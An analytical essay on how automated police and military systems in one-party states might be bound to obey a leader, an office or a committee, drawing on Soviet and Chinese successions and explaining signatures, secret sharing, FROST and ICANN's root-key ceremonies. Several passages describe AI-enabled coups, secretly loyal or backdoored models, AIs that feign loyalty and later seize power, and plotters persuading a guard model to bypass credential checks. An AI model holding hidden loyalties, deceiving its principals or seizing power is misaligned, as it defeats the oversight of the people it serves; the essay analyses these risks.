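# Binding automated coercive systems to a person, an office or a collective body

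## Why it matters whose orders an automated force accepts

An automated coercive system is a machine, or a network of machines and software, that a state uses to watch people, confine them or use force on them, and that does at least part of this work without a person deciding each step. The term covers autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets on their own, as well as policing robots and drones, and surveillance and detention systems that determine whom a checkpoint stops or which doors stay locked. States have so far done most of this work with people, who have their own views about whose orders count. A machine has only the *authorization rule* that its designers build into its software or hardware, which determines whose orders it will carry out.

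Such a rule can take three basic forms. *Personal binding* names one individual, identified by a credential such as a code, a device or a fingerprint. *Office binding* names a post, such as the chairmanship of a military commission, and gives authority to whoever holds it, so the system also needs an up-to-date register of office-holders. *Collective binding* requires approval from several members of a body, such as four out of seven, and cryptographers have long had tools to enforce such a threshold.

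While a leader is healthy and unchallenged, the choice among these rules makes little difference, because the same person holds the credentials, occupies the office and dominates the committee. The choice matters when that person dies, falls ill or loses the support of colleagues. Personal binding then favours whoever can get hold of the leader's credentials, office binding favours whoever controls appointments, and collective binding favours whoever can put together enough votes.

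There is no documented case of an automated force going through a succession struggle, so the effects of each rule have to be inferred largely from how human guards, soldiers and party committees have behaved.

### Party rule without a referee

The problem is sharpest in single-party states, where the party's own bodies choose the ruler. Most surviving single-party states follow the Soviet pattern. A party congress elects a central committee of a few hundred people, which elects the party leader and a politburo of perhaps two dozen. China's politburo has a smaller inner body, the standing committee, which has had seven members since 2012. A military commission commands the armed forces, and its chairman is normally the party leader. Formally, the smaller bodies get their authority from the larger ones, but in practice the people at the top usually settle matters among themselves and the larger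 bodies ratify the result.

In a constitutional democracy, a disputed succession can go to a court that both sides expect to obey, but a ruling party in a dictatorship has no such court above it. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik treats it as a defining feature of dictatorship that no independent authority can enforce agreements between a ruler, his allies and the people who do the repressing, and that violence is always available to settle a quarrel. Of the 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008 and whose removal Svolik could explain, 205 were removed by regime insiders, such as officials and the commanders of the ruler's guards, and 32 by popular uprisings. The count leaves out leaders who died naturally or left by a regular procedure, so it describes removals rather than successions after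 a death.

Svolik thinks party bodies such as a politburo or standing committee are useful because, when they meet regularly under fixed rules, their members learn what the leader is doing and can tell sooner if he is taking more than his share. But to stop him, somebody has to be willing to give an order, and somebody armed has to be willing to follow it.

### The arrests of 1953 and 1976

Joseph Torigian has made the strongest case that party rules decided little in struggles for power. His dissertation, Torigian (2016), *Prestige, manipulation, and coercion*, studies the power struggles of Nikita Khrushchev, Deng Xiaoping and Kim Il Sung, and calls weak institutionalization the defining feature of one-party states. His book *Prestige, Manipulation and Coercion* (2022) narrows the comparison to the Soviet Union after Stalin and China after Mao. Torigian finds that the winners had revolutionary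 prestige, damaging information about their rivals, and the support of the army or the political police, rather than the most popular policies or the best claim under party rules.

Lavrentii Beria's fall is the clearest example. After Stalin died in March 1953, Beria ran the Ministry of Internal Affairs, which included the political police. His colleagues on the Presidium, as the politburo was then called, wanted him gone but could not simply vote him out. Khrushchev explained why in a recollection quoted in Time's *Khrushchev*: "The Presidium bodyguard was obedient to him." Beria could have told the men in the next room to arrest everybody at the table. So the plotters brought in a second armed force. Soldiers had to check their weapons on entering the Kremlin, but the defence minister, Nikolai Bulganin, arranged for a group of generals and marshals to keep theirs. They waited in a side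 room during the Presidium meeting of 26 June. Georgii Malenkov, the premier, pressed a hidden button, and Marshal Georgii Zhukov came in and ordered Beria to put his hands up.

According to Torigian, Beria's removal broke the party's rules in several ways. The Presidium had no right to make such personnel decisions, which belonged to the Central Committee. Removing a Central Committee member required a two-thirds vote of that body, and the accused had a right to take part. Beria spent the session that decided his case in a military bunker, unable to reach the Central Committee or his own troops. The plotters replaced the chief prosecutor with a more pliable man, and General Kirill Moskalenko, who had helped make the arrest, sat on the court that condemned Beria. Historians have found no official transcript of the Presidium meeting, and it is not certain that a vote took place. In one of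 Khrushchev's accounts, Malenkov reached for the button that signaled the arrest before any vote. In another, Khrushchev raised his own hand first.

The armed men in the building had to decide on the spot whether to obey a person, an office or a collective body. The plotters had already asked another marshal, who refused. When Zhukov's group burst in, some Presidium members seemed to think he was staging a coup of his own. Malenkov gave the order as chairman of the Council of Ministers, relying on the authority of his office. Moskalenko later appealed to a collective body, defending his part as "an assignment of our party, our CC, its Presidium". Nobody can say whether the guards next door answered to Beria personally or as minister. Brian Taylor, another scholar of the Soviet military, thinks the officers had every reason to see the order as legitimate, while Torigian thinks the plotters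 stretched party rules much too far for that. Anyone setting up an automated guard would have had to settle this dispute before the meeting began.

China's case came 23 years later, soon after Mao's death in 1976. His chosen successor, Hua Guofeng, and veterans of the revolution moved against four radical leaders known as the Gang of Four, who included Mao's widow, Jiang Qing. Troops of the Central Guard Unit, which protected the leadership, made the arrests. Marshal Ye Jianying, the defence minister and the army's most senior leader, backed the operation. The radicals had built a workers' militia in Shanghai outside the army's control, but it did not help them in Beijing.

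Hua then held the top posts in the party, the military and the government, and still lost to Deng Xiaoping. In the Democracy Paradox interview *Deng Xiaoping is Not Who You Think He is*, Torigian says Deng worked for Hua's removal by meeting dozens of people while Hua was abroad. Hua's friends urged him to fight, but he declined because he had seen what such struggles did to the party. Once Deng was in charge, the standing committee did not meet, because Deng did not want to give other elders a chance to speak. An automated force bound to the office would have taken orders from Hua, who would not have wanted to use it. A force bound to the standing committee would later have depended on orders from a body that did not meet.

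Two reviewers accept much of this account but dispute the rest. Victor Shih (2023), reviewing *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion*, finds the evidence on the army and secret police persuasive but thinks Torigian dismisses institutions too readily. He argues that party hierarchy limited the contest to a handful of people. No county chief bid for the leadership, and generals with hundreds of thousands of troops never tried to take it. Shih adds that people who keep following a rule can make it harder to break, even without an outside enforcer. He also says the book doesn't explain why the secret police mattered so much in Moscow and so little in Beijing. Felix Wemheuer (2024), also reviewing the book, doubts that policy differences were as small as Torigian claims, questions how new the Chinese story is, and suspects him of taking memoirs and the statements of interested parties too literally.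 This last criticism matters for 1953 because the account of that year relies heavily on the victors' recollections.

Neither objection changes the fact that armed units made both arrests. Torigian also accepts that institutions play a role. In CCP Watch's *Joseph Torigian on Elite Transitions in the USSR and the PRC* (2023), he calls these struggles "a knife fight with weird rules". Losers seldom leave the party, winners take care to make their victory look proper, and generals do not set up military dictatorships. Some of these habits rest on belief in the party, and those may not carry over to an automated force that has no beliefs.

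### What changes when the soldiers are machines

Human forces sometimes refuse to carry out their commanders' orders. In December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceauşescu ordered his security forces to disperse a hostile crowd in Bucharest. As protests spread, the army refused to keep using force, and within three days Ceauşescu was under arrest. He was executed after a summary military trial.

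Whether soldiers support a coup also depends on what they expect other soldiers to do. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, a group that studies the effects of advanced AI, explained this to Daniel Filan in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers want to avoid a bloodbath and end up on the winning side, so a plotter tries to make it look as if he has already won. He seizes the radio station and announces, without overdoing it, that the senior generals are with him. Or he calls the commanders together, tells them that they have all agreed, and waits to see whether anyone objects. A minority of an army can win this way because the majority may prefer the old government, but its members do not know that about one another and cannot safely ask.

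Radio broadcasts and signs of who is likely to win don't sway a robot that checks credentials, and crowds can't appeal to its conscience. That removes much of what plotters do in Singh's account, and also much of what stops them. Heather Roff made an early version of the argument on the blog Duck of Minerva in 2016. Rulers have always depended on people who are corruptible, jealous and fickle, and have had to keep at least some of them satisfied. A ruler with autonomous weapons would not have to pay those weapons or give them status.

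Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar take the argument furthest in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They warn that leaders could build an AI workforce, including soldiers, to obey one person or a small group, a property they call *singular loyalty*. They do not expect this to happen by default, because there will be pressure to make military systems follow the law, but they give three reasons why it might. A head of state who is formally commander-in-chief can make a respectable case that the machines should obey him. Correct behaviour is hard to specify when authorities disagree about what is legal, and people may not trust a machine to judge. And in a war or an emergency, there is less oversight. In one of their scenarios, a government trains its robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first, and the robots carry out some illegal orders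 as a result.

The same paper treats secret loyalties as a separate danger. A developer hides these loyalties inside a system that appears to serve its owner, and an openly stated authorization rule would not protect against them.

These arguments concern machines that do not yet exist in the form required, and the scenarios are invented. The report's proposed remedies are also meant for democracies. The pressure for legal compliance they depend on is probably weaker where the ruling party controls the courts and the press. An older objection, which Roff raised against her own argument, is that rulers need bureaucracies, and bureaucracies consist of people. Somebody has to repair the robots and update their software, and anyone who can change the authorization rule or the credentials has power that whoever gives the orders must take into account.

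Even partial automation can matter. A reader's comment under Roff's post pointed out that riot-control robots with remote human operators would already shift the balance. The operators could be few, unarmed and closely watched, and a small number of armed loyalists could keep them in line. Davidson told Filan that a plotter might need only a tenth of an automated force if the rest did nothing in a constitutional crisis. That figure is an illustration, not an estimate, but the example shows that a system's *default state*, meaning what it does when no valid order reaches it, can decide a struggle just as an order can.

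An attacker who breaks into an automated brigade may gain control of it, whereas one who destroys a tank brigade only weakens an enemy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how a dictator might build totally loyal police and military robots and use them to put down uprisings. The same passage lists ways others could take over such a force, including political subversion, backdoors, instructions inserted by insiders, and cyberattack.

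Some writers think human disobedience is worth keeping for its own sake. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites nuclear history, when human control was necessary to avoid a world war, and asks whether military AI can leave room for similar refusals. The paper suggests that if it cannot, perhaps nobody should build it.

An automated force that obeys only the ruler solves the problem of unreliable subordinates while the ruler lives, but it may have no one to obey once the ruler dies. Human bodyguards in that position will turn to a deputy, an old patron or whoever seems likely to take power, whereas a machine will accept a new commander only if its designers provided for one.

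### How far automation had gone by late 2026

States in 2026 were far from having the automated forces that these arguments describe. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) examined six deployed systems: China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform, Russia's Sfera, Israel's Lavender, American licence-plate readers, British facial-recognition vans and a Dutch system, SlimmeCheck. These tools recognise, flag or score people, and officials, police officers or soldiers then act on the result. But Sania and colleagues found that weak compliance by users cancelled out human oversight, and that centralised systems under executive direction, especially in security and military institutions, often escaped formal oversight. Their sample covers only systems with enough public documentation in English, so it may well miss the most secret ones.

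*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) traces how military AI has moved closer to the point of decision, spreading from back-office trials into intelligence, operations and support for commanders. The paper focuses on the risk that a private supplier will keep restrictions on how a military may use its model, and argues that the state should keep final authorization of any action. This is already a dispute over who can authorize or forbid a machine's actions, though it is between a government and a company rather than between rival heirs.

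International law offers little help so far. Before a November conference in Geneva, Human Rights Watch warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that failing to act would leave civilians dangerously exposed. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the 128 states parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons then could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition.

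The literature discussed here identifies no state that has disclosed a rule for whom its autonomous forces should obey after the leader's death. This is only weak evidence that no such rule exists, because a government that had one would have good reason to keep it secret. If it published the rule, rivals would know which person, office or committee to capture.

### A hypothetical succession

An invented case makes the three rules easier to compare. The leader of a one-party state is both party chief and chairman of the military commission, and sits on the seven-member standing committee. An automated internal security force guards the leadership compound, runs the capital's cameras and checkpoints, and can detain people without a human officer present. The leader dies with no agreed successor. Both posts are now vacant and six committee members remain, while the force is still running.

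The country is imaginary, but some of its features are plausible. ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo* (October 2026) reported that purges had reduced China's Central Military Commission to two people, Xi Jinping and General Zhang Shengmin. If the chairman of such a commission died, only one member would remain.

In the hypothetical case, the six survivors meet inside the compound, as Beria's colleagues met inside the Kremlin, and at least one survivor is afraid of another. A rule that the dead leader may have chosen years before determines whom the machines outside the door will obey, if anyone.

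## How a machine checks that an order is authorized

Suppose that, in the hypothetical succession, the force guarding the leadership compound receives a message ordering its machines to close the gates and let nobody out until six in the morning. The vice-chairman of the military commission is listed as the sender. Before the gates close, software has to determine who sent the message and whether that person is authorized to give such an order. The steps below come from ordinary computer security and are applied to an armed force by analogy.

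### From order to action

The vice-chairman's device writes the order in a fixed format that lists the action, the place, the start and end times, the sender's identifier and a serial number. It then attaches proof of where the message came from, usually a digital signature. The force's software checks this proof (*authentication*), then looks up whether the sender is entitled to give this kind of order (*authorization*). Next it compares the order with standing policy, which might limit a lockdown to twelve hours or require a second approval before the force detains a committee member. If the order passes, the gates close, and the software logs the message, the time and the result of each check.

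A person can pass authentication without being authorized to give an order, or be authorized but fail authentication. The vice-chairman may prove his identity but have no right to seal the compound. The machine may also reject the order of a newly elected chairman who does have that right, because nobody has registered his key yet.

Somebody also has to link each key to a person in the first place. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Choong and colleagues, 2025), published by NIST, the American standards agency, calls this step identity proofing and treats it separately from authentication. Under the guidelines, a system can use the result of authentication itself or pass it on to another system. If the compound's gate controllers rely on a central server to authenticate senders, whoever runs the server can make them accept an impostor, and a cut cable can leave them unable to accept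 orders from anyone. If each controller authenticates senders itself, it needs its own up-to-date records.

The records a machine needs to check an order depend on the authorization rule. Personal binding requires only an enrolment record that links the leader's name to a credential, such as a public key or a fingerprint template. Office binding also requires a register of office-holders, and an error or forgery in that register transfers command even if everyone's credentials are sound. Collective binding requires either a list of members with their credentials and the approval threshold k, or a single public key whose matching private key is split among the members.

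### What a signature proves

A digital signature uses two linked numbers, a private key that the sender keeps secret and a public key that every machine in the force stores. Someone who captured a machine could not use the public key to give orders to the others, whereas a shared password would let them do so.

A machine can check an order using a Schnorr signature, a common kind of digital signature. The designers fix a point G on a mathematical curve. The sender's private key is a number s, and the public key is P = sG, which is s copies of G added together. To sign a message, the sender picks a new random number r and computes R = rG. A hash function, which turns any text into an unpredictable number, combines R, P and the message into a number c. The sender then computes z = r + cs, and the signature is the pair (R, z). The receiving machine recomputes c and tests whether zG = R + cP.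 The two sides match for a valid signature because (r + cs)G = rG + c(sG). If someone changes "six in the morning" to "seven" in the message, c changes and the test fails.

The scheme is safe only as long as nobody can compute s from P, a task called the discrete logarithm problem. A large enough quantum computer could do it, so a force meant to last for decades would need a way to change its signature scheme.

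The private key usually sits in a tamper-resistant device, such as a smart card or a hardware security module, which signs messages internally and does not release the key. A thief then has to take the device, and its owner may notice the loss. But the device will sign for anyone who has it and can unlock it.

Orders carry serial numbers and expiry times so that an enemy can't record a genuine order to open the gates and replay it a month later. Credentials can expire too, and an administrator can *revoke* one early by publishing a notice that it is no longer valid. A machine that has lost contact won't receive the notice, but short-lived credentials limit how long it will accept a stolen one. If the chairman's credential expires every seven days, a thief can use it for a week at most. Someone has to keep renewing it, though, and leaders who are in hiding or deadlocked may fail to.

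These checks establish that a particular key was used to sign a particular message. They don't show that the key's holder consented, had mental capacity or was lawfully appointed. The signature would still be valid if an aide pressed an unconscious leader's finger to the reader, if a rival held a gun to the leader's head, or if the signer was a minister whose appointment broke the party's own rules. In 1953, a digitally signed order from Malenkov would have proved that his key was used to authorize Beria's arrest, but not that the arrest was lawful.

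### Access by name and access by role

In *identity-based access control*, each protected action has a list of the people who may perform it. Personal binding is the extreme case, in which the list has only one name. *Role-based access control* uses two tables, one that assigns people to roles and one that assigns permissions to roles. When a new chairman takes over, an administrator edits one line in the first table, and all the chairman's permissions pass to the new holder. The method is well established. It became an American industry standard, INCITS 359, in 2004, according to NIST's history.

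Role-based access also limits what office-holders can do with their authority. On many computers, the owner of a file can let anyone else open it. Role-based systems usually prevent this, on the grounds that the files, or here the gates, belong to the organization. A chairman could command the force but could not lend that authority to his son. The tables can also separate duties, so that the official who requests an arrest is never the one who approves it.

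The administrator who maintains the register of officeholders becomes very powerful, because the software checks whether a man's name is in the register and has no way to verify that a party congress really elected him.

### Splitting a key among several people

The simplest way to require a minimum number of approvals is to collect separate signatures and count them. Under a four-of-seven rule, the gate controller checks each signature against its list of members and acts once it has four from different people. The log then records who approved the order. Designers can also divide a single key so that no member can use it alone.

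Adi Shamir published the classic method, *secret sharing*, in 1979. It relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line and one point does not. Suppose the secret is 5 and any two of three members should be able to recover it. A person or program called the dealer picks a random slope, here 3, and forms the line f(x) = 5 + 3x. All arithmetic is modulo 17, so only the remainder after division by 17 counts. The members receive the values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 11 and 14. The secret is the value at x = 0, which no member receives.

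Members 1 and 2 subtract their shares to find the slope, 11 − 8 = 3, then subtract the slope from 8 to get the secret, 5. Members 2 and 3 find the same slope and subtract it twice from 11. The shares of members 1 and 3 differ by 6 over two steps, so they also get a slope of 3 and a secret of 5. Member 1 alone learns nothing about the secret, because each possible secret from 0 to 16 matches exactly one line that gives 8 at x = 1, and all of these lines are equally likely. For a threshold of four, the dealer uses a curve of degree three, which four points determine. A real system might use a 76-digit prime number instead of 17.

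Shamir's method is vulnerable when members combine their shares, because the complete key then exists on a computer, and whoever controls that computer can copy the key and act without the committee from then on. A *threshold signature* avoids this problem because the members sign together without ever assembling the key. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (RFC 9591), by Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, describes one such scheme.

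FROST takes two rounds. In the first, each participating member generates random numbers and publishes commitments that fix the numbers without revealing them. In the second, each member receives the message with everyone's commitments and returns a partial signature. A coordinator, who needs no secret information, then adds the partial signatures together.

The small numbers from the example show why the sum works. Members 1 and 2 can rebuild the secret as 2 × 8 − 1 × 11 = 5, where the multipliers 2 and −1 depend only on which members take part. Suppose their random numbers are 6 and 9, and the hash value c is 3. Member 1 computes 6 + 3 × 2 × 8 = 54, which leaves 3 after division by 17. Member 2 computes 9 − 3 × 11 = −24, which leaves 10. The total is 13. A single person who held the whole key and picked the random number 6 + 9 = 15 would have computed 15 + 3 × 5 = 30, which also leaves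 13. The two members have therefore produced the same signature as the full key would, and neither has revealed a share. In the real protocol, each member uses two random numbers and ties one of them to the message and the list of signers, which blocks forgeries that worked against earlier schemes.

The gate controller needs no special software, since it checks the finished signature exactly as it would check one person's. For the same reason, the signature does not show which members took part, and a state that wanted to know would have to keep a separate record. If a chosen signer drops out or sends a faulty part, the attempt stalls and the coordinator has to try again with other members, which gives reluctant members some bargaining power. Connolly and colleagues also recommend that signers check each message before signing it, so that they do not approve whatever reaches them.

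Members can get their shares of a FROST key in different ways. A trusted dealer can create the key and hand out the shares, but the dealer then holds the whole key for a time, and the members have to trust that no copy survives. If a ruling committee let its security ministry act as dealer, the ministry could keep a copy of the key. Members can avoid this risk by generating the key jointly, through distributed key generation.

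A thief who steals one share this year and another next year may eventually reach the threshold. *Proactive* schemes guard against this by refreshing the shares. In the example, the members add to their shares the values of a random line through zero, say 4x. The line becomes 5 + 7x and the shares become 12, 2 and 9. The secret is still 5, but a thief who combines member 1's old share, 8, with member 2's new one, 2, gets 14. With related methods, the current members can pass the key to a new committee, even one of a different size, without changing the public key stored in the machines.

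Refreshing works only if people delete their old shares. Suppose a committee of seven with a threshold of four expels four members, and all four have secretly kept their old shares. They can still sign valid orders together, because the key has not changed. To shut them out, the state has to create a new key and get every machine to accept it in place of the old one.

### The internet's root key

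ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the domain name system, has guarded the system's root key under a k-of-n rule since 2010. The system translates website names into numerical addresses. Computers can check signatures on these translations, and the chain of signatures starts from this single key. ICANN looks after the key through an affiliate that performs the work of the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA).

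IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven cryptographic officers to activate the hardware security module that holds the root key. The key that decrypts the module's encrypted backup is split into seven shares, any five of which can reconstruct it. The operator has two sites, in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California, each with its own seven officers. In November 2026, IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* listed fourteen officers, seven holders of recovery shares and twelve people in reserve. None of them may be affiliated with ICANN, its affiliate or Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone.

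The officers usually meet for a ceremony four times a year. A month or two before each one, Verisign prepares a file of the keys it wants signed for the next quarter, according to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023). The organization that requests the signatures is therefore not the one that signs. Each officer brings the key that opens a safe-deposit box inside the facility. The box holds a smart card, and three cards activate the module. The policy document prints the PIN for all the cards, 11223344, so the boxes, the tamper-evident bags and the witnesses provide the protection. No signature may be valid for more than 21 days or expire more than 180 days ahead, so the officers' approval runs out unless they meet again to renew it.

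At the ceremony of 12 November 2026, the officers and staff signed the keys for the first quarter of 2027. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026) provides the script, the computer logs and footage from three cameras as public downloads. The logs cover four signing runs: one to proceed with a root key change already under way, one to stay at the current stage, and two to back out. The operator therefore had these alternatives signed before it knew which it would need.

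Changing the root key takes years. Staff generated the new key in April 2024 and published it in January 2025. According to IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, many of the computers that check signatures come to trust a new key after seeing it signed by the current key for a set period. CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* gives that period as 30 days. It also reports that the operator had to retire an earlier replacement, generated in 2023, because its hardware was no longer supported. The new key began signing on 11 October 2026. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, relays ICANN's announcement that the change had gone as planned, with some reports of affected systems. The operator expects to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027 and, by the schedule in IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies*, to delete it in April. An heir could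 use this method to get a force's machines to accept a new key only if somebody could still sign with the old one.

The operator can bypass the three-of-seven rule if the officers cannot attend. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) directs staff to try to find another date first. If time runs short, they drill open the safe-deposit boxes and film the event. If neither site is accessible, they generate a temporary root key somewhere else. Five officers at a site are enough to block a ceremony under the normal rule, but the cards they guard are in the operator's building, and the operator can drill the boxes open. Its own procedure and the number of people watching restrain it from misusing that access.

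The operator also controls who the officers are. Under IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives*, it selects them from volunteers, may dismiss one who attends no ceremony in a year, and may retire anyone who has served for more than five. A departing officer is supposed to attend a last ceremony and hand over to a successor, according to IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles*. That can't happen if the officer dies in the role, as Dan Kaminsky, a security researcher who held one of the seven recovery shares, did in 2021. IANA lists his replacement only from 2022, but the other six shares were enough for a recovery in the meantime.

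IANA (2026) reported that auditors had found no exceptions in the handling of the root key for sixteen audits in a row. That is good evidence that a k-of-n rule can survive retirements, a death and several generations of hardware. It is much weaker evidence that such a rule would hold in a politburo, because the root key's officers are volunteers who gain nothing by capturing the key, follow a timetable published months ahead, and have no reason to fear that the others will have them arrested.

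### Gate and judgement

The signature test, the register and the threshold together form a cryptographic gate, a fixed program that always gives the same output for the same inputs. An engineer can examine it line by line, and appeals to loyalty or revolutionary history cannot change its output. But it checks only the credential and any policy someone wrote in advance. If no policy distinguishes closing the compound's gates from firing on the people inside, the right signature will authorize either.

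A trained AI model can interpret the order and its context. It might detect that state television had announced the leader's death an hour before his signed order arrived, or that an order to detain five of the six surviving committee members would leave too few to approve anything else. It could require confirmation or reject the order. It could also check for signs that a leader was confused or under duress, although this would be a guess based on speech, video and circumstances.

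Those guesses depend on the information the model receives, and a faction that controls the broadcasts and the camera feeds can give it a false picture of events. The model's behaviour comes from training rather than from a short written rule, so its designers cannot list in advance everything it will do. Conflicting instructions, like those given to the robots in Forethought's scenario, make its behaviour even harder to predict. A plotter who could not forge a signature might instead try to persuade the model that the emergency made one unnecessary. This would resemble the radio announcement in Singh's account of coups, but it would be addressed to machines.

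Designers can reduce this danger by checking credentials first and allowing the model only to delay or refuse orders that have already passed. A persuasive story then cannot get an unauthorized order accepted, but a faction with no credentials could still disable the guard by convincing the model that a genuine order was given at gunpoint. Many rulers would also not want a guard that could refuse their orders.

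Lawful appointment is the hardest thing for either kind of system to establish. The gate accepts whatever the register contains. A model could read the party constitution and the minutes of the meeting, and might well notice a missing vote. But if the surviving leaders disagree about whether the meeting was valid, there is no court above them whose ruling the model could look up.

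## Systems that obey a named leader

Personal binding is the simplest of the three rules to build, because the force needs only one enrolment record, for one named person.

### Tying a machine to one person

The simplest credential is a personal key, which the leader carries in a tamper-resistant device. Because the device signs for anyone who can unlock it, designers would probably add a biometric check. A sensor measures a fingerprint, iris, face or voice and compares the reading with a stored template. Two readings of the same finger never match perfectly, so the designers have to choose how close a match to accept. A loose setting lets in more impostors, while a strict one may shut out a leader whose voice has changed after a stroke. The leader also can't replace a copied fingerprint as he could a stolen card.

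When a leader authorizes an order by fingerprint, a gate controller across the city receives only a message from a remote reader reporting a match, and whoever controls the reader can send that message. A safer design uses the fingerprint just to unlock a device, which then signs the order.

Designers could also train an AI model to serve one individual, giving it the singular loyalty that Forethought's researchers describe. Such a model could act on the leader's known wishes without an order, but it would still need a way to recognise him. A thief could command it if it relied on his key, and a good imitation might be enough if it relied on his voice, phrasing and usual requests.

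No leader can approve every arrest himself. He would sign standing instructions and delegate limited powers to subordinates. For example, he might sign a statement that the commander of the compound guard may close the gates until Sunday. The machines would check the commander's signature against that statement, and the statement against the leader's key. Even under personal binding, most orders would come from other people, and some of their powers would remain valid after the leader died.

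### What the ruler gains

Human guards may start obeying a deputy once the ruler is gone, which gives the deputy a reason to get rid of him. If automated guards are bound to the ruler personally, a deputy who kills him doesn't gain control of them. A committee that votes him out doesn't gain control either, because the machines still obey him. Forethought adds that a ruler who took power with human help could later replace even his closest allies with loyal AI systems, leaving few human supporters who could desert him.

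This protection has gaps. Beria's captors held him where he could not reach his troops, and a leader cut off from his device would be just as helpless. A plotter with armed men of his own may only need the machines to stand idle. If the leader enrols an heir to prevent chaos after his death, he gives the heir a reason to hasten that death. Political scientists call this the crown-prince problem.

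### The dispute over machine loyalty

Some writers doubt that a ruler could count on such a force. Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. These states control people partly through fear of punishment and partly through loyalty, honour and sacrifice for the cause. An autonomous AI agent responds to neither. The police can't jail it or frighten it into a confession, and it can copy itself or move elsewhere. It can imitate devotion to the party, but Veitch holds that this is not loyalty in the human sense.

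Writers who expect alignment to work, meaning that developers can reliably give an AI system the goals they intend, reply that a ruler wouldn't need to threaten or inspire it. According to Forethought, leaders have to earn and maintain the allegiance of human staff but could build unwavering loyalty into an AI workforce. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a regime could make that loyalty permanent by saving a snapshot of a perfectly loyal model and repeatedly replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies, so that no copy had time to drift.

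The argument about punishment is the weaker part of Veitch's case. Rulers can deter guards with punishment because guards have interests, but a program that only checks signatures has none. His claim that autonomous systems will develop unpredictably is harder to answer. Copying a snapshot of the model prevents later drift but also copies any flaw in the original. Engineers could only simulate the leader's death beforehand, so the first real test of the model's behaviour would come when he could no longer correct it.

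A model may also be loyal to someone other than its leader. Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, describes how an attacker could instil a hidden loyalty by tampering with training data, although he thinks defenders have structural advantages. Forethought's warning about coups also applies if alignment fails. A plotter might unwittingly use AI systems that only pretend to share his aims, and win power for a while before they took it from him, so their unreliability would endanger him without making his rivals any safer.

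Nobody has settled this dispute with evidence from an armed force. The leader will eventually die, even if the optimists are right and the machines serve him perfectly.

### The night of the death

Suppose the leader in the hypothetical succession dies in his bedroom at two in the morning. A doctor, two aides and the head of his human bodyguard are with him. The six surviving committee members are asleep elsewhere in the compound, and the automated force has no record of the death. The leader's device is on the bedside table, the aides know the PIN, and his finger may still work on the fingerprint reader.

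For the next few hours, these four people can give orders in his name. They can confine the whole committee, or they can wake one member and offer him the device. A member who fears arrest will bid for it even if he has no wish to rule, because he can't risk a rival having it. The device will be worth much less once the news gets out, the credential expires or somebody enrols a new commander, so the aides have good reason to hide the death and bargain quickly. None of them needs a seat on any party body. A private secretary who knows a PIN could matter as much as the armed guards in the next room did in 1953.

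Designers could limit this danger by requiring regular proof that the leader is alive. For example, the force could send a new random number to the leader's device each day, and he would have to unlock the device with his finger to sign it. A recording of an earlier reply wouldn't work because the number changes. However, the signature proves only that somebody has unlocked the device. The sensor could also check for a pulse, or the system could ask the leader to read random words aloud, although voice-cloning software can do that too.

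The interval between checks is a compromise. A daily check gives the entourage up to a day before the force registers a missed reply, but with an hourly check the machines would treat the leader as dead if he slept through the night. Surgery, a long flight or a broken reader could have the same effect, and a plotter could end a living leader's authority by jamming the connection for long enough.

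Forged voices and video matter most where the system, or a human operator beside it, accepts spoken orders. They can also deceive people in other ways. Aides who hold the device that the machines obey might broadcast a fake greeting from the leader to keep anyone from asking questions. A rival without the device might forge an announcement of the leader's death so that the machines or their operators stop obeying it.

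A leader may sign orders in advance, such as one to seal the compound if he misses three checks, or one to arrest a minister he distrusts. After his death, an aide could sign a similar order and date it to the week before, and both signatures would be valid. To tell the orders apart, the force would need a time stamp from a clock that the aide could not alter, or a log that received each order when the leader signed it.

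### What the rule provides for after death

A ruler can choose in advance what happens to his authority, and the simplest choice is for it to end when he dies. His key and the powers he has lent to others then stop working, and the machines enter their default state. The device that holds his key becomes worthless to his entourage, but only once the system registers his death. Whoever holds the device will try to delay that moment, and those who fear its use will try to bring it forward. A doctor who can certify the death, or a technician who can enter it in the system, gains power over both groups.

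A rule that passes command to a named heir avoids a gap in command when the leader dies. The force stores the heir's key but ignores orders signed with it until it receives proof of the leader's death. Rivals then have a reason to attack the heir, steal his device or dispute the death. The leader could lower the risk to himself by keeping the heir's name encrypted until his death, but the survivors would then learn it from a machine and might well suspect a forgery. The record can also become outdated when power shifts. If China had had automated guards that stored Hua Guofeng's key as Mao's heir, they would have kept obeying him after he lost power to Deng, until somebody changed the record.

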